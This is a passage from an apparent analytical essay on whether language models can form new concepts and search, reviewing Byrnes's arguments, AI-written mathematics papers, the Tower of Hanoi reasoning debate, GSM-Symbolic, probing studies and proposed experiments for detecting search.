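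A reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay suggested avoiding the slow updates with Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI presented in February 2026. Doc-to-LoRA trains a second network on many earlier cases, so that it can read a new document and immediately output a small change to the language model's weights. The change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but two matrices with an inner dimension of 8 need only 65,536 numbers. The second network replaces the slow updates with a direct prediction, much as amortised inference replaces search with one. Byrnes called the ideas cool but said they were not "real" continual learning, by which he means learning that keeps building on itself.

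For facts, these methods remove much of the first deficiency, because one text can be enough if a model first works out what it implies. In that respect they are closer to Byrnes's student than plain gradient descent is. But the tests measure whether the model knows what the passages say or imply, not whether it can take a concept from a passage and develop it. And a model that doesn't understand a text in its context will write poor notes about it. Repeated training might solve this, since each round could help the model understand slightly more in the next. The published results don't show whether a model could do this for 500 rounds without forgetting what it learned in the early ones.

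### Mathematical results as evidence of invention

Recent results in mathematics look like a much harder test, because a solution to an open problem can't be in the training data. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reported two examples from the same month. In one, Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem about a generalisation of prime numbers, and the model solved it.

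The other was by an OpenAI model, which disproved the unit distance conjecture in May (Schneier on Security, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, 2026). In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Refuting this requires arrangements of ever more points in which the number of such pairs exceeds *n*^(1 + ε) for some fixed ε above zero.

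On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unnamed, unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 groups, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

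The claims have had very little independent checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three for errors within 24 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the cause was a wrong sign, and the company revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the true error rate could be very different, because the figure covers only one company's first day of corrections. A company representative said that about half of the results appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

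Many of the others come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is strong protection against a wrong sign, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. International Business Times reports that an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, so the most famous claims are not yet strong evidence. Even if only the formally checked results hold up, a transformer-based system will have proved a good deal that no person had proved before. That would rule out the crude version of the objection, that language models can only repeat what people have written.

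### Solving a problem and forming a concept

Byrnes's objection is subtler, and an example from algebra helps illustrate it. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later, Évariste Galois worked out which equations such formulas can solve. To do this, he introduced the concept of a group, which describes the ways of rearranging something that preserve its structure. Abel answered a question that others had already posed. Galois also answered a question, but mathematicians and physicists still use groups for purposes unrelated to fifth-degree equations.

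Someone working on an open problem knows what to look for, and others can check a proof once someone has one. Search does well on this kind of task, whether people write the search or a model learns it through reinforcement learning. Someone inventing a new concept has no such target, and people find out whether the concept was worth having by using it, often for many years. Wide use can also start late, as it did for Galois, who died in 1832 and whose main work was not published until 1846.

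A comment under the essay *it's in the literature* cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who in February 2026 saw little sign of models building theory by themselves, as opposed to proving results within existing frameworks. The commenter considers the unit distance result a proof within an existing framework. Nobody has had time to classify all the October manuscripts, and a long proof may well contain a useful new idea that its title doesn't mention.

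According to Fakti.bg, the wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that two others depended on. So some of the manuscripts build on shared work, though the chain of steps is short. Byrnes's gadget would need a chain of hundreds of such steps, and an error near the beginning could invalidate most of it.

Other people can build on a concept only if they can understand it. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы* (2026) summarises an article in The Conversation that describes a mathematician who read one of OpenAI's manuscripts because its problem had long especially interested him. He found the text so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. This is one reader's view of one manuscript, and a correct proof can be badly written. A better sign, proposed by a commenter in one of the online debates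 about Byrnes's views, would be mathematicians using many concepts from the models' reasoning in further theory. The commenter would find that surprising and alarming.

### What Byrnes kept and what he changed

Byrnes still thinks a model's understanding has to be in its weights, and he is much surer of it than he was in 2020. He now calls his forecast about linear algebra a "strong prediction" and says it fits what people observe. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, people doing very original work report that models fall back on standard concepts, and models struggle with large private codebases unlike anything on the internet. These observations are compatible with his view, but they give little reason to prefer it to other views. A company would pay for training data even if its models learned well from context, because knowledge in the weights doesn't have to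 be read again for every question.

He now accepts that written reasoning removes, in principle, the cap that the layers put on deliberation. He argues instead that the layers limit how much new understanding a model can extract from the text in any one pass. The 2026 argument assumes only that some concepts take many successive steps to absorb, not that intelligence is a search over generative models.

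In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes also argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that language models make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He expects an AI with such an algorithm to reach human level with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train language models in 2022. The brain proves that some algorithm can learn new concepts efficiently, but that doesn't rule out language models learning them by other means.

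In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Byrnes described himself as someone who expects language models to plateau before they transform the world. In June 2026 he added a note saying that he basically stands by the essay but regrets the word "plateau". He points out that chess engines keep improving and will never take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This version of his view is compatible with nearly any success in mathematics, so how testable it is depends on how well he specifies what language models will remain bad at. That makes the linear algebra experiment valuable, because it could prove him wrong.

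The most practical reply to Byrnes is that AI systems may not need what he describes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and a good external memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Byrnes's critic in the 2026 discussion suggests that AI research in particular may be largely recombination. Another commenter long agreed with Byrnes that learning in context would not be enough, but found that drawing the obvious conclusions from this view made his predictions worse. He now leans towards betting that occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning will be enough.

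That bet is plausible for work that stays close to existing concepts, and the experiments with self-written training material are a reason to take it seriously. It is less plausible for a field where no one has found the basic concepts yet, because the model would have to write good explanations of ideas that neither it nor anyone else understands. People have done this, but slowly and with many mistakes, and each generation could build on what the last one had learned.

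## What tests can and cannot show

If someone ran Byrnes's linear algebra experiment and the model failed, its defenders could blame the textbooks or the wording of the questions. If it passed, Byrnes could suspect that the training data still contained some linear algebra. Most tests of language models leave room for both kinds of doubt. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A system can fail because of the circumstances of the test, or succeed by using a different competence from the one the tester had in mind.

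In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case, an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever a judge says something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and gives the next line. It would seem intelligent even though it only looks up replies.

Nobody could build this machine. If the judge makes 20 remarks and chooses each from 1,000 options, the machine must store 10⁶⁰ conversations, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A real system that handles so much variety must use a more compact method, though not necessarily a search. But the answers to a benchmark of 1,000 published questions would fit in a small file. Memory is therefore a much more plausible explanation for success on a fixed set of questions than for success on an endless supply of new ones.

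### Whether failed prompts prove that an ability is missing

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories about everyday situations. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and can't smell the mixture. GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus and Davis took such answers as evidence that the model didn't understand the world it wrote about. They deliberately chose hard questions and dropped those that a game running on GPT-3 answered well, so their results don't show how often GPT-3 fails on ordinary questions.

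Gwern Branwen reran prompts that Marcus had used against GPT models, changing the wording and settings, and often got sensible answers. Branwen concluded that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, not to give correct answers. A story that dwells on a drink its hero can't smell might well be about a poisoning, so a continuation in which the hero dies could reflect knowledge of fiction rather than ignorance about the drink.

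The arithmetic partly supports Branwen. If a model gives a good answer 10% of the time, 20 attempts will all fail 12% of the time. Thirty failures in a row would make a success rate above 10% unlikely, but only for that wording of the prompt. Successes can also mislead. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will almost certainly be right at least once in 20 attempts, and a person who picks the best of 20 stories supplies some of the knowledge.

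Marcus and Davis had anticipated the objection, pointing out that nobody can know beforehand which wording will work, so finding one that does is little reassurance. This is a good argument against relying on GPT-3, but a weaker one about what GPT-3 could compute, which was Byrnes's concern. Failure is better evidence that a model lacks an ability when researchers have also trained it on the task, as in the star-graph experiments. Retesting the old prompts on current models would show little, because the prompts and the debate about them have been online since 2020 and may be in the models' training data.

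### The Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

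Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of different sizes. They analysed 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The models solved small puzzles but almost never solved large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models almost always failed, the models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or for a puzzle with jumping checkers did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

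*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the tests were to blame for the models' failures. Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. The Apple team had marked models wrong for not getting six or more pairs across the river in a boat for three, which is impossible. The Tower of Hanoi answers were also very long: at ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. One model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded.

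Lawsen ran only a few trials, and he conceded that most models had collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit. He suggested that the models misjudge how much room they have. His programming test could also overstate a model's ability, the opposite of the flaw he criticised, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could write the program from memory.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. They also replied that with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the models usually made their first wrong move within about the first 100. The models mostly failed the river crossing with three or more pairs, though the three-pair version takes only 11 moves. These replies answer the objection about length fairly well.

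Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. On solvable river crossings, however, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It did worst with four or five pairs when the boat held three.

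The puzzle with 100 pairs requires almost no search. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and never leaves an actor without their agent. With five pairs and three seats, very few sequences work, so the solver has to search for one. The model therefore had the most trouble with the case that required the most search, although ten trials of each case on one model are weak evidence.

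### Noise that looks like a collapse

Failures at the Tower of Hanoi are much weaker evidence about search, because a simple rule gives every move. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, put such a rule in the prompt and labelled the disks in random order so that models could not reproduce a known solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors in attention that build up until they push the model towards a wrong token.

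Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, the amount of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp( −1 / (*r* × *c*²) )

where *c* is the number of moves. With an invented *r* of 0.0001, it gives:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | almost 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
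| 9 | 511 | 4% |

The model is the same at six disks as at eight. Its drop in performance on the Tower of Hanoi looks sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found similar drops on nine puzzles with a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They proposed that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But they noted that compounding errors would also produce a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, so the shape of the curve can't show whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

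Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of their data from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition but worked when they made the model follow a fixed procedure, which suggests that the model had been switching methods. The formula has two adjustable numbers and can fit many shapes of curve, so the fit doesn't prove that attention is the source of the noise. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens, but this doesn't count against Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, because the noise they describe comes from inside the network.

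One of the Apple results is harder to explain this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made an error before move 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk of error, the number of disks should have little effect on when the first error comes.

Testing the parts of a task separately is more informative than an overall score, which does not show which part caused a failure. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and requires them to write each move and the resulting state, so that researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks. Futuhi and Sturtevant moved the arithmetic in their own transformer's Tower of Hanoi procedure to a separate component and found that most of the earlier failures had come from the arithmetic, not the planning.

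### Familiar problems with new details

A model that has memorised a problem should score lower when the details change. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), also at Apple, tested this in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems from the well-known GSM8K collection into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions than on the originals.

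In another test, the researchers added irrelevant remarks to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy on the test fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

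*Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (Desi Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) examines the statistics behind the reported drops in score. If a model gets 80% of such questions right on average, its score will vary by about four points by chance between sets of 100, and many of the drops were about that size or smaller. The new versions could also contain harder numbers than the originals, which would lower every model's score even if none had memorised anything.

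That criticism doesn't apply to the kiwi test, where the largest drops were far too big to be chance, but the cause of those drops is in doubt. School problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so a reader might assume that the small kiwis matter. The study didn't test people, so it doesn't show how many would make the same assumption.

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method for solving it the same, so a model that passes may just have learned the method. Changing how the problem looks is a harder test. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Pro block-stacking puzzles, then the same kind of puzzle as an abstract graph without blocks. The model found plans close to the shortest in both forms, so it is unlikely to have been reciting memorized answers.

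A model could also solve a puzzle without either reciting or searching. The study suggests that the model breaks each puzzle into a series of simple lookups, which avoids searching all the combinations. Lawsen points out that a simple procedure can quickly find nearly shortest plans for stacking blocks. Only the guaranteed shortest plan is hard to find, so a model that produces a nearly shortest one may not be searching much.

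### Whether a network uses what a probe finds

Probing a network's activations raises the same problem. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Zhichen Dong and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything. The probes could predict features of the answer, such as which animal would appear in a story, and the researchers called this planning.

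Hanna and Ameisen accept only causal evidence of planning. They reran the animal test, giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second that introduced a new animal. On Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes again predicted the animal fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at the last position of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If a plan at that position controlled the story, the model should have switched to the other animal. It switched in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal usually stayed the same.

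A probe can predict the animal in a story even if the model hasn't planned it, because the prompt contains clues. If the first sentence mentions a pond, a duck is more likely than a fox. The activations may record the pond, and the model may pick the animal only when it reaches that word. The words before the animal also did little to narrow the choice. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many other animals.

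The swap would have left intact any plan stored at an earlier position, because the model could still read the rest of the original prompt. The swap also worked better in Llama-3 8B than in the other models. Hanna and Ameisen have good evidence that the last position seldom decides the animal, but weaker evidence that the models had no plan anywhere. Dong and colleagues count successful decoding as planning, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

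Interventions, like prompts, can miss things, so how convincing a negative result is depends on how thorough the search was. When Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, replacing the output of any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, and replacing the three most likely heads together had almost no effect. Replacing the five most likely changed the rhyme 46% of the time. If they had tested only single heads, they might have concluded that none of them mattered.

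### Comparing people and models fairly

Many claims about what models lack depend on comparing them with people. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that a difference in behaviour reveals a difference in competence only if both sides worked under similar constraints. He suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

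Andrew Lampinen's *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2022) shows how much test conditions can affect comparisons between people and language models. Earlier research had concluded that people were better than models at sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" must agree with the distant "keys". But the people had received training with examples and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had and handled deeper nesting than the people had faced. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

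Comparing people with models on the Tower of Hanoi requires the same care. People usually have the disks in front of them, whereas the models had to keep track of the disks in text. A fair comparison might ask people to write out all 255 moves for eight disks without touching any. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. That defence makes sense if the test is meant to measure what the model can do alone, but not if it is meant to measure what an AI system can do. One model's ARC-AGI-3 scores under two harnesses show how much the results can differ.

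### Evidence that would point to search

Suppose a language model is trained to find routes of up to ten streets through networks of one-way streets, and it gets 90% of new routes right on networks it hasn't seen. It can't be looking up memorized routes, because the networks are new, but it could still be using a shortcut, such as preferring junctions that the prompt mentions often. Four further tests would help show whether it searches.

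The developer could vary how many tokens of reasoning the model may use. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% with 500 tokens to 90% with 8,000. That would be some evidence of search, but not enough to establish it, since extra tokens also help with long multiplication, which needs no search. A better test is to have the model find routes through networks where the routes are equally long but the number of dead ends differs. A model that explores alternatives should need more tokens when there are more dead ends, while one that follows a fixed rule should need about the same number.

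Longer routes would test whether the model's method works beyond the length of its training examples. If the model gets 90% of ten-street routes right and is equally likely to go wrong at each street, it should get about 81% of 20-street routes right, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A score near 81% would suggest that the model is applying the same method to the longer routes. If accuracy fell to chance, that would suggest either that the method works only at the trained length or that the model ran out of layers or tokens. Giving the model more tokens would help distinguish between these explanations.

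Wrong answers can also help distinguish search from a preference for frequently mentioned junctions. A search that stops too early should produce routes that are correct up to some fork and then follow a branch the model had not finished checking. In the star-graph experiments, many wrong answers likewise lay on the correct branch. A model that prefers frequently mentioned junctions would tend to head towards them regardless of where they lead. Researchers should write down both predictions before looking at the errors, since almost any pattern can seem to fit a search afterwards.

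Finally, researchers could change an intermediate result inside the model. Suppose they find activations that seem to record that junction K leads to the goal, and replace them with activations from when the model was given a network in which K is a dead end. The model should then abandon the route through K and take the next best one, which the researchers have named in advance. If it does so 70% of the time, but only 5% of the time after random changes of the same size, the model uses the record of K in choosing a route. Hanna and Ameisen used a control of this kind. Strengthening the features for "accountant" helped their models choose "an", but strengthening randomly chosen features did not.

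If the model passed all four tests, that would be very strong evidence that it searches for routes. But the prompt lists every street, whereas Byrnes's conjecture is about models that a system has to combine for itself. To test the conjecture, the researchers would have to replace the streets with possible causes, and the route with a combination of causes that explains some data. The number of causes in the combination would correspond to the route's length, and plausible but wrong explanations would correspond to dead ends.
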